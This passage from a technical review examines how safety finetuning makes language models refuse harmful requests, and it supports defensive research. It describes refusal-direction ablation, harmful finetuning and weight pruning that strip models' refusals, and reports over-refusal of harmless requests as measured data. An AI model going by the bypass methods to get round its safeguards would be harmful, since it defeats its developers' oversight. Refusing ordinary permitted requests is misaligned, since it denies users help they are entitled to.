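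Harmless training examples change the result. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a standard form of the training error in which harmful examples have weight α and harmless ones have weight 1 − α. Add one harmless prompt c_k for each trained category, and assume that the first step pushes equally hard towards refusing and answering. Then

w ∝ α·s·g + ((2α − 1)/n)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n).

At α = 0.5, the category directions cancel and only the shared direction remains, even with one category. At α = 0.8 and n = 1, the harmless question about poisons scores 0.6 and the unseen harm only 0.2, so over-refusal remains. The cancellation also requires harmless examples on the same subjects as the harmful ones, because an unrelated example, such as a tiramisu recipe, has no component along the poison direction and so can't cancel it.

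Taking more steps would not change the comparison in the table, because with equally common categories w grows longer but keeps the same direction. In a real model, some harms are more common in the data than others, and their directions gain weight sooner. The toy model also has no depth, so it cannot represent a danger that arises only from a combination, such as mixing bleach and ammonia. Its activations never change, so it cannot form new features, which is the possibility in dispute.

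### Toxic vectors that survive preference training

The best-known study of how preference training changes a model internally is about toxic text, not refusal. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters. Each neuron in its MLPs adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity. The researchers trained a toxicity probe and collected the 128 vectors closest to the probe's direction. Several of these vectors made particular kinds of insult or obscenity more likely. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

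DPO barely changed the toxic vectors, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Small changes spread over many layers shifted the residual stream away from the values that activate the toxic neurons. To check this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They suspect the changes were small and widespread because DPO penalises the model for departing from its original predictions.

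Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute this account's claim about toxic neurons. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average post-DPO activity. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 and 17% in Mistral, but only about 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma. After DPO, slightly more than half of all MLP neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the rest pushed more, for a net reduction.

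Four groups of neurons together reproduced all of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and Mistral and, by Yang and colleagues' scores, about 85% of it in Llama and 94% in Gemma. The selection method partly explains this result, because the researchers included a neuron only if it pushed less towards toxicity after DPO. Excluding neurons that pushed more towards toxicity makes a large effect easier to obtain.

Both studies found that the neurons' output vectors stayed almost the same, so the dispute does not affect the conclusion that DPO changed the conditions under which existing features were active. But the dispute does give reason to doubt that the change consists of a few strengthened or weakened links. If safety finetuning connects harm to refusal in the same way, the connection may consist of thousands of tiny changes, none of which would stand out in a comparison of weights.

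### New outputs and larger circuits

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that finetuning usually adds a small "wrapper" over what a model can already do. An ability that seemed to have disappeared returned after a few steps of further training. If safety finetuning works the same way, it would leave the model's knowledge of harm in place and change how the model uses it.

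*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examined such a change more closely in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each prompt paired a task with a subject, much as "design" can be paired with "bicycle" or "bomb". Neither part alone made a prompt unsafe, since "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are both acceptable. Safety finetuning taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with an empty token.

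The researchers then looked at ΔW, the difference that safety finetuning made to a layer's weight matrix. ΔW had a large effect on unsafe prompts and almost none on safe ones. Its output was mostly in directions that the layer's old weights could not produce. After finetuning, a single direction accounted for 62% of the variation among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones. The researchers repeated the tests they could on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and found similar clusters of safe and unsafe prompts and similar new output directions.

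The new output directions show that finetuning can add something to a layer, but the inputs ΔW responds to matter more for the connection hypothesis. The artificial models had learned the tasks and materials before safety finetuning taught them which combinations to refuse. This resembles forming a general feature from older parts. But Jain and colleagues concentrated on the last layers, and finetuning had changed the earlier layers too, so the difference between safe and unsafe prompts that ΔW responds to could be partly new. Feeding activations from before finetuning into the changed layer would show how much of that difference was already there.

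Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a skill the base model already had. Given sentences such as "The apple is in box F", Llama 7B had to say what a particular box contained. When the researchers replaced the output of all but 72 attention heads with each head's average, the model kept its full accuracy of 66%. Finetuning on arithmetic raised the whole model's accuracy to 82%. The same 72 heads alone, with their finetuned weights, reached 73%.

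The old circuit improved by 7 points out of a total gain of 16. When Prakash and colleagues searched the finetuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original heads. Finetuning had strengthened the old circuit and added to it. A similar result for refusal would be closer to amplification than to connection, because the base model's circuit already performed the whole task.

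### When finetuning does build a feature

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise account of when training favours old features, based on networks simple enough to solve exactly. Many settings of the weights fit the finetuning data equally well, and training arrives at the one with the lowest total penalty, where each feature's penalty depends on how strongly pretraining used it. In the paper's formula, if the weights before pretraining have a scale of 0.001 and the two layers start out balanced, the penalty for using a feature at strength 1 is about 0.23 if pretraining used it at strength 1, and about 2.95, roughly 13 times as large, if pretraining did not use it. If the initial scale is 100, the two penalties are almost identical, and pretraining no longer gives old features an advantage.

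Finetuning therefore does not always favor existing features over new ones. Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes, including one in which the network reuses pretrained features and also keeps changing them. They found that the initial weights had similar effects in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but they did not test which regime describes safety finetuning in a language model.

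In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) prove that finetuning can learn a feature absent from pretraining while keeping the old ones. Their network has one spare neuron with very small input weights, and its output weights adjust much faster than its input weights. The spare neuron can therefore turn towards the missing feature before the other neurons move noticeably, whereas in the earlier example a new feature grew slowly because both its weights were small. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, regardless of how many features pretraining supplied.

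In this proof, however, the old features cannot fit the finetuning data, so the error remains until the new one forms. Whether refusal is similar depends on the safety data. If existing concepts of harm are enough to tell which prompts to refuse, the error soon becomes small and leaves little training signal for building a new feature. If the data require a distinction the model lacks, such as a developer's particular rule about medical advice, finetuning is more likely to build one.

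Experiments on language models also show that pretraining affects what preference training can do. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model trained on different data in the last part of pretraining. After supervised finetuning, none refused significantly more or less often than the version that had received safety data. After the same DPO training, that version refused significantly more than four of the other five. Pretraining had left a difference that became measurable in refusals only after DPO. This difference could have been a better representation of harm, which DPO connected to refusal, or a latent tendency to refuse, which DPO amplified.

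Preference training may also fail to make any usable connection. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three unsuccessful attempts to teach refusal to a Brazilian Portuguese model with DPO. In one attempt, the model learned to rank refusals above harmful answers almost perfectly in training, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO rewards a change in the relative probability of two given answers, so a refusal could become a thousand times more probable and still be less probable than compliance. The project attributes the failure to the small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply.

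### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023) introduced a chat model finetuned on only 1,000 examples and proposed a broader idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) identifies three kinds of support for it: researchers can adapt a base model with few examples, by changing few weights, or with a prompt alone. Each measures "superficial" differently, and critics have attacked the hypothesis for this vagueness. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result.

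The superficial alignment hypothesis is about what a model can do, while the connection hypothesis is about how its features lead to one behaviour. If a base model could already refuse harmful requests and finetuning only had to make refusal more likely, that would fit the superficial hypothesis and the amplification account. The connection hypothesis requires more from finetuning, because a general feature for harmful requests is more than a choice of format. Galichin and colleagues also conclude from their refusal experiments that finetuning does more than select a format.

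*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of a chat model's behaviour a base model could gain from a shallow change to how it selects each token. The change was enough for the tests of safety and toxicity, but not for those of school mathematics or truthfulness. Because it acts on the base model's final activations, it can produce the right refusals only if those activations already distinguish the requests to refuse. The success on safety suggests that they did, at least for the prompts in the test. It does not show that ordinary finetuning makes the same shallow change.

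### Whether long reinforcement learning is different

The arguments for reuse apply best to short finetuning. Developers now also train models with long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and learns from their scores. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities, and *Capsule Lens* (2026) lists findings on both sides.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has. The researchers examined 29 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. But another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the researchers regard as a modest improvement in reasoning.

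The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from harder tasks and carefully staged training. *h1* (2025) trained a model on increasingly long chains of mathematics problems. The trained model still outperformed the original when both had 128 attempts at each problem. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and after three rounds of training, its best result from two attempts was better than the original model's best from sixteen. If the original model already had these abilities, more attempts should have revealed them.

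A model can gain a new ability without gaining new features. If a problem has 16 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 65,000 attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 44% of the time using the same features. Measurements of features fit this explanation better than the idea that finetuning builds features wholesale. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained crosscoders on the base version of Qwen3 4B and a series of later checkpoints. Reinforcement learning added few new features, though it kept changing which ones mattered most. Supervised finetuning formed its features early and then mainly adjusted their strengths.

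None of these reinforcement learning experiments trained a model to refuse. The closest evidence on refusal comes from Labunets's comparison of OLMo 2 1B checkpoints. The difference-in-means direction had no useful effect on refusal in the base model, but it did after supervised finetuning. The direction was nearly the same after DPO and reinforcement learning, and ablating it at those later checkpoints reduced refusals more than ablating it after supervised finetuning. The stages differed in data and length as well as method, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences strengthened the effect.

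## What each hypothesis predicts about how refusal generalises, and what tests show

Developers can train a model on only a small sample of the harmful requests it will receive, so refusal has to generalise to the rest. The connection hypothesis predicts that a model will refuse a kind of harm missing from its safety data if it recognises the harm and this activates the general harmful-request feature. The toy model of safety data showed that this requires the new harm to have something in common with the old ones. The hypothesis predicts that the model will answer if it doesn't recognise the harm, or doesn't register that a user is asking for it. It also predicts that the model will refuse harmless requests that activate the same features. Later training could weaken the link between recognition and refusal while the model still recognises harm.

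Under the amplification hypothesis, a base model's tendency to refuse a request best predicts whether the chat model will refuse it. If finetuning instead builds refusal from scratch, the best predictor is the request's similarity to the safety finetuning examples.

| Situation | Connection | Amplification | Built from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm missing from the safety data | Refuses if it recognises the harm and links it to the general feature | Refuses if the base model tended to | Refuses if the request resembles the safety examples |
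| Language missing from the safety data | Refuses if its harm features respond to that language | Refuses if the base model tended to in that language | Probably answers |
| Harmless request that looks harmful | Refuses if the request activates harm features | Refuses if the base model tended to | Refuses if the wording matches the safety examples |
| Later training to comply | Recognition can survive the loss of refusal | Refusal weakens, perhaps to the base model's rate | The new detectors may disappear along with refusal |

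These predictions often coincide because requests for similar harms share wording, and because a base model is more likely to decline a request if it recognises the harm. To separate the hypotheses, an experiment has to measure separately whether the model recognises the harm, how often the base model refuses the request, and how closely the request resembles the safety data.

### Harms missing from the safety data

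The most direct test would train a base model to refuse some categories of harm, such as fraud and hate speech, and then ask it for help with others, such as weapons. Researchers would also measure how well the base model recognised each untrained category and how often it already refused such requests, to see which better predicted the finetuned model's refusals. It is unclear whether anyone has run this full experiment on a language model. Many safety datasets would not suit it, because their designers try to cover every kind of harm. The safety examples in *Think Before Refusal*, for instance, cover seven categories, including violent crime, suicide and illegal weapons.

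One experiment comes fairly close without any finetuning. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) gave the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B a prompt with five example exchanges, including two they had added that showed an assistant responding to a harmful request. The models answered at most 6% of the requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, two collections that cover many kinds of harm.

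Two examples cannot cover all those harms, and the models' weights never changed. So the base models must already have represented enough to extend refusal from the examples to other requests, which is evidence that finetuning does not have to build this from scratch. The result fits amplification best. The experiments with Pythia showed that describing a polite assistant can be enough to make a base model refuse, so the prompt may have brought out an existing habit. Running the same prompt without the two safety examples would show how much they contributed.

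Training that removes refusal for some kinds of harm also removes it for others. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, finetuned the chat model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 300 harmful requests from a general collection, paired with compliant answers, then tested it on three benchmarks of malicious programming. The share of requests that it gave harmful answers to rose from 8% to 98% on the first benchmark, from 26% to 97% on the second and from 31% to 92% on the third. Two training sets that consisted of malicious programming weakened refusal less.

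If each kind of harm were linked to refusal separately, general examples should have affected responses to programming requests less than programming examples did. However, the general examples may have included some programming requests, such as ones about hacking.

Tian and colleagues also tested a defence that repeatedly trains the model to refuse eight fixed prompts from AdvBench while it learns from the harmful data. Averaged over five models and the three benchmarks, the rate of harmful answers fell from 95% to 23%. The rate for the original chat models was 52%. Training on eight prompts therefore affected responses to hundreds of different programming requests. But these models had already had safety finetuning, so the prompts could have maintained an existing general refusal mechanism, and the result doesn't show how that mechanism first formed.

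Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, came closest to a proper test on held-out categories, but they studied compliance rather than refusal. They looked for weights that help a chat model write a harmful answer once something has got round its refusals. For a weight w, they estimated the effect of removal as

change in error on the harmful answer ≈ −w × g,

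where g is the rate at which the error rises with w. If w is 0.5 and g is −0.2, removing the weight raises the error by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less probable. The researchers spared the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks and set the others with the largest effects to zero. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

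When researchers pruned weights chosen using one category of harm, such as malware, the models also gave substantially fewer harmful answers in other categories, such as hate speech and physical harm. The researchers excluded prompts that belonged to both the category used to choose the weights and the category being tested. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Different kinds of harmful answer therefore depend on some of the same weights, and these are at least partly separate from the weights used to recognise harm.

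Finetuning seems largely responsible for this arrangement. As finetuning progressed in Olmo 3, the weights became easier to remove without damaging ordinary abilities, especially during preference training. Base models from the Qwen family showed some of the same separation, but they already refused some requests. These results are consistent with all three accounts, because a shared mechanism for complying does not show that training on one category would teach a model to refuse another.

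Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked more directly at how a particular kind of harm contributes to a general representation. They studied the chat models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 100 matched pairs of prompts for each of 11 categories. In one pair, the first prompt asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the second asks for the same plan with heirloom tomatoes. They computed a harm vector for each category by difference in means, and a general harm direction from a mixed set of prompts. They then removed the general direction from each category's vector, just as ablation removes a direction from an activation, which left a residual perpendicular to the general direction.

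But when the researchers added a residual to a harmless prompt's activations at one layer, the activations in later layers usually moved towards the general harm direction, and moved further than when they added a random direction. Later layers evidently turn some category-specific information into a general signal of harm. Under the connection hypothesis, refusal can extend to new kinds of harm only if a conversion like this happens.

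But these were finished chat models whose safety data may have covered all 11 categories, so each conversion could have come from training on that particular category. The researchers also kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their general harm direction may partly represent refusal.

A larger rise in harm judgements did not always bring more refusals. In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but it made the model refuse only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points, but it made the model refuse 7.1%. The order of the categories by their effect on harm judgements was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 (1 means an identical order). Their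 order by effect on refusal varied more, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80.

One would expect this if the models had learned similar concepts of harm from pretraining on similar text, and their developers had then linked those concepts to refusal differently. But the experiments used at most 100 prompts, so Qwen's two refusal rates correspond to about one and seven refusals. Noise this large would also lower the correlations.

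Yu and colleagues' circuit finetuning had a weak effect on the unsafe XSTest requests, which is some evidence that refusal depends instead on how closely a request resembles the training data.

### Other languages

Translating a request changes nearly all of its words but leaves the harm the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They computed the refusal direction from English prompts in several chat models and ablated it while the models answered 572 harmful prompts in each language. Compliance rose greatly in every language. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also raised compliance, usually to around 90% or more.

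Refusals in these languages therefore depend on a shared part of the model. Under the connection hypothesis, finetuning connected this part to concepts that several languages already shared after pretraining. But the same result could also arise if finetuning built a new refusal feature that draws on such concepts, if the base model's existing refusals were already shared across languages, or if the developers included several languages in their safety data. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to finetune a base model on English safety data alone and then test it in other languages.

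Sharing a refusal direction also didn't make the models equally safe in every language. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that three models answered with no ablation. It also gives a silhouette score, which measures how well harmful and harmless prompts separate inside the model. For each prompt this is

(b − a) / (the greater of a and b),

where a is the average distance to prompts of the same kind and b is the average distance to prompts of the other kind. With a = 3 and b = 4, the score is 0.25. A higher score means a cleaner separation.

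| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: answered | Score | Qwen 2.5 7B: answered | Score | Gemma 2 9B: answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models fail to refuse in some languages because they don't separate harmful from harmless prompts clearly enough. This would fit the connection hypothesis well, since refusal would be failing where recognition is weak, but the scores for Yoruba fit the explanation in only one of the three models, Gemma. Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it answered harmful requests in Yoruba more than 20 times as often. Qwen shows the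 same mismatch.

Llama and Qwen may separate Yoruba prompts by subject or style without recognising the harm. Or they may recognise it but link it too weakly to refusal in Yoruba. Some of the apparent compliance could also be nonsense. The researchers translated the answers into English and gave them to an automatic classifier, which might count a garbled answer as compliance because it contains no refusal. Asking the models in Yoruba whether each request could cause harm would help distinguish these possibilities. Measuring how often the base models refuse in Yoruba would test the amplification account, which predicts that they rarely do.

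### Unusual formats and harms that need inference

A model can withhold help without writing a refusal. In informal notes from November 2025, Anthropic describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When the prompt began with a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. Answering at chance hid the information better than always choosing the wrong option would have, because a consistently wrong answer to a two-option question reveals the right one.

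The model still seemed to represent which answer was correct, since a feature for correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The failure came later, in the attention heads that normally carry the correct answer to later tokens. An attention head scores each earlier token by adding up interactions between features at that token and features at the current one. Suppose the correct option normally scores 2 and the wrong one 0. If the interaction between a harm feature on the correct option and a refusal feature at the current token adds −3, the correct option's score falls to −1, and the head attends to the wrong option instead.

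The researchers found an interaction of this kind between features for harmful phrases and a feature they call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary conversations, that feature is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Steering against it raised accuracy to 93%. Making the model assess the wrong option as more harmful raised accuracy to 81%, but making it assess the correct option as less harmful didn't reliably help. Anthropic suspects that the model's assessment of harm is spread over more features and layers than the refusal feature.

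This is good evidence that a link between harm and refusal can operate in a format where a standard refusal would be out of place. The result is harder to explain if finetuning only taught the model to produce certain words after certain requests, unless the safety data contained similar questions. A simple version of amplification predicts a weaker form of the same behaviour in the base model, but the base model answered every question correctly. Anthropic presents all of this as preliminary and leaves open whether finetuning created the mechanism or extended one from the base model to a new context.

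The prompts stated the harmful purpose openly, so the experiment did not test harms that a model has to infer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to infer the harm in two other prompts. It refused the request for a bleach and ammonia advertisement, but began to answer the prompt with the hidden word "bomb". The connection hypothesis predicts both results if the model inferred the harm before responding to the first prompt but not the second. Rewording a harmful request can also stop a chat model from refusing it. Amplification predicts much the same failures, because a base model's tendency to refuse would also depend on recognising the harm.

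### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal shows which features finetuning has actually linked to refusal. Kim and Kim finetuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only how the safety examples responded to the harmful requests. Some responses had a standard refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") followed by a reason. Others had only the refusal or only the reason. In a further version, the reason named the requested action, for example "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". The table gives the percentage of requests that the finetuned models answered:

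| Safety responses | Llama 3.1 8B: AdvBench (harmful) | Llama 3.1 8B: XSTest (harmless) | Mistral 7B: AdvBench (harmful) | Mistral 7B: XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason | 2 | 39 | 1 | 49 |
| Refusal only | 3 | 48 | 5 | 56 |
| Reason only | 2 | 71 | 4 | 75 |
| Reason naming the request | 4 | 80 | 6 | 83 |

Dropping the standard refusal almost doubled the share of harmless requests that Llama answered and made it only slightly less safe. Training used the same harmful requests in every version, so the difference came from the responses. The form of the response therefore affects which features training links to refusal, so refusal doesn't simply extend to whatever the model recognises as harmful.

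Repeating the same opening seems to matter more than the wording of the refusal. When Kim and Kim began each reason with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests, nearly as few as with the standard refusal. Using 15 different refusals instead of one raised the share answered from 39% to 55%. This is probably because a fixed opening lets the model reduce its error using any feature that distinguishes the safety examples from ordinary instructions, such as alarming words. A reason has to fit the particular request, so training on reasons rewards the model for representing what the user wants.

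In another experiment, they added the standard refusal only when the harmful request contained a chosen word, such as "shoot" or "steal". About 51 of the 256 responses then had it, and the rest gave only a reason. They tested Llama on 50 harmless requests for each word:

| Word | Answered, no standard refusals in training | Answered, standard refusals for this word | Answered, standard refusals for another word |
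|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For "shoot" and "steal", the effect was mostly specific to the word. Kim and Kim say that compliance for the other words stayed comparable, but "money" is an exception. Standard refusals for any of the other four words cut the share of harmless "money" requests answered from 60% to 42%, so only 6 of the 24 points lost were specific to "money", a difference of three requests out of 50.

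Finetuning can evidently attach refusal to a word as well as to a concept of harm. This fits the weaker built-from-scratch account, in which refusal depends on phrases common in the safety data. It also fits a broader version of the connection hypothesis, in which finetuning links refusal to any existing features that help predict it, including features for single words. The experiment does not support a narrow version in which finetuning links refusal only to concepts of harm. Amplification alone doesn't explain the differences, because each version of the training started from the same base model.

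### Losing refusal after further finetuning

If the connection hypothesis is right, a model could stop refusing while still recognising harm. Tian and colleagues tested this in three of the models they had finetuned to comply with harmful requests. For each model, they trained probes to distinguish 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones, all about cybersecurity. In the later layers, a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one more than 97% of the time, about the same as before the harmful finetuning. Yet the finetuned models gave harmful answers to 97% to 98% of a set of cybersecurity requests from HarmBench. Across five models, the probability of opening with a refusal ranged from 0.52 to 0.92 before the harmful finetuning and from 0.03 to 0.07 after it.

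Information that separates harmful from harmless requests clearly survived the finetuning, but the probes could have relied on vocabulary, which there was no reason to expect finetuning to erase. The researchers also trained new probes after the finetuning, so the result doesn't show that the representation stayed the same. The direction between harmful and harmless requests turned by 54 degrees on average, and by 72 degrees in Llama 3.2 3B. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that recognition survives, because their harmfulness scores barely changed when they trained models to accept harmful instructions. Neither result can be used to distinguish connection from amplification or from the weaker built-from-scratch account, because all three allow the concepts from pretraining to remain after refusal is lost.

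A model can also begin to refuse and then comply. After finetuning on one of the malicious programming datasets, Qwen2.5-Coder assigned a probability of at least 0.3 to a refusal opening on all 110 harmful requests tested. For 83 of them, it gave harmful content after a refusal opening. The finetuning had largely preserved the link from the request to the opening words, but those words no longer ensured that the model would refuse.

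Tian and colleagues also found that after harmful finetuning on the general collection, the five models refused an average of 59% of harmless XSTest requests, up from 4%. They don't explain the increase. If the figure is right, the models could still refuse but no longer did so for the right requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that finetuned models can produce incoherent answers, which make judgements of safety unreliable. Someone would need to read the answers to check whether they were coherent refusals.

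Even finetuning on harmless data can weaken the signal that leads to refusal. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with a version finetuned on medical text. They measured the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along several directions, relative to the spread within each group, and found that it was smaller in the medical model. For harmful prompts, layer 13 also added about a quarter less along the refusal direction. This drop came almost entirely from a weaker signal from earlier layers, rather than from changes to layer 13's own weights.

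This doesn't match the prediction that only the link between recognising harm and refusing would break, because the separation between harmful and harmless prompts had weakened too. But the medical model still refused all 100 plain harmful requests, so the damage mattered only when someone tried to get round its refusals or asked for harmful medical help.

Chhabra and colleagues then restored refusal using the original chat model's refusal direction, without further training. They changed some of the finetuned model's weights so that a layer's output h became

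h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r,

where r is the original direction, α sets the strength, and Π keeps only the part of h that is typical of harmful prompts. If r has length 1, α is 0.5 and r · Πh is 4 for a harmful prompt and 0.2 for a harmless one, the change adds 2 along the refusal direction for the harmful prompt and only 0.1 for the harmless one.

The largest improvement was in a version of Gemma 2 9B finetuned on financial text. Before the change, it answered 21% of plain harmful requests and 72% of harmful requests about finance. Afterwards it answered 0% and 7%, and its refusal rate on harmless instructions rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The method works only if the finetuned model still responds differently to harmful prompts, so some recognition must have survived. The later layers must also still have turned the original direction into refusal. But that direction came from a finished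 chat model, so the method's success after more finetuning is compatible with all three accounts of how the direction first formed.

### Choosing safety data and monitoring recognition

If the connection hypothesis is broadly right, developers should choose safety examples for the variety of harms they cover rather than for their number, and add harmless requests on the same subjects. Kim and Kim's results support including explanations that name the request and varying how responses open. The explanations should still amount to a clear refusal, since models trained on them answered harmful requests slightly more often. Training should also cover the whole response. When Tian and colleagues' defence trained only the first word of the refusal, the models gave harmful answers to 62% of requests, compared with 23% when it trained the complete refusal.

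Before adding training data for a language or a kind of harm, a developer could check whether the model already recognises the harm in that setting. If a model can explain in Yoruba why a request is dangerous but still answers it, a small number of Yoruba refusals may be enough to teach it to refuse. If it can't explain the danger, it may first need more text about the harm. Imitating refusals without that knowledge could teach it to react only to particular words. Filtering harmful text out of pretraining could make this problem worse, judging by the results from the models pretrained only on safe text.

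A monitor that looks only for refusals would miss a model that recognises harm and complies, and it could also miss the withheld multiple-choice answers. A probe can look for recognition in the model's activations instead, but its training examples must separate harm from refusal. The probe in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) was trained on harmful prompts that a model refused and on harmless prompts. It was more than 95% accurate, but it could have learned to detect either harm or refusal, because the two always occurred together in its training data. A probe for harm also needs harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

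Vocabulary is a problem here as well, because a probe may detect words associated with harm rather than harm itself. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a probe that identified ten kinds of harm from the last token of a prompt. For each kind, the probe scored a prompt that involved it above one that didn't 89% to 97% of the time. The average was already 90% at the first layer, where the model has done little more than gather the words of the prompt. To use the probe to monitor whether a model recognises harm, a developer would need to check that it gives low scores to harmless prompts with the same words.

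Further finetuning can also make an old probe misleading. If harmful and harmless prompts lie 10 units apart along the new harm direction, a probe whose direction is 54 degrees away measures a gap of only about 5.9, and at 72 degrees the gap is about 3.1. A fall in the old probe's score could therefore mean that the model has stopped recognising harm or now represents it differently. Training a second probe on the finetuned model would help tell which, provided its test prompts differ in harm and not just in subject or wording.
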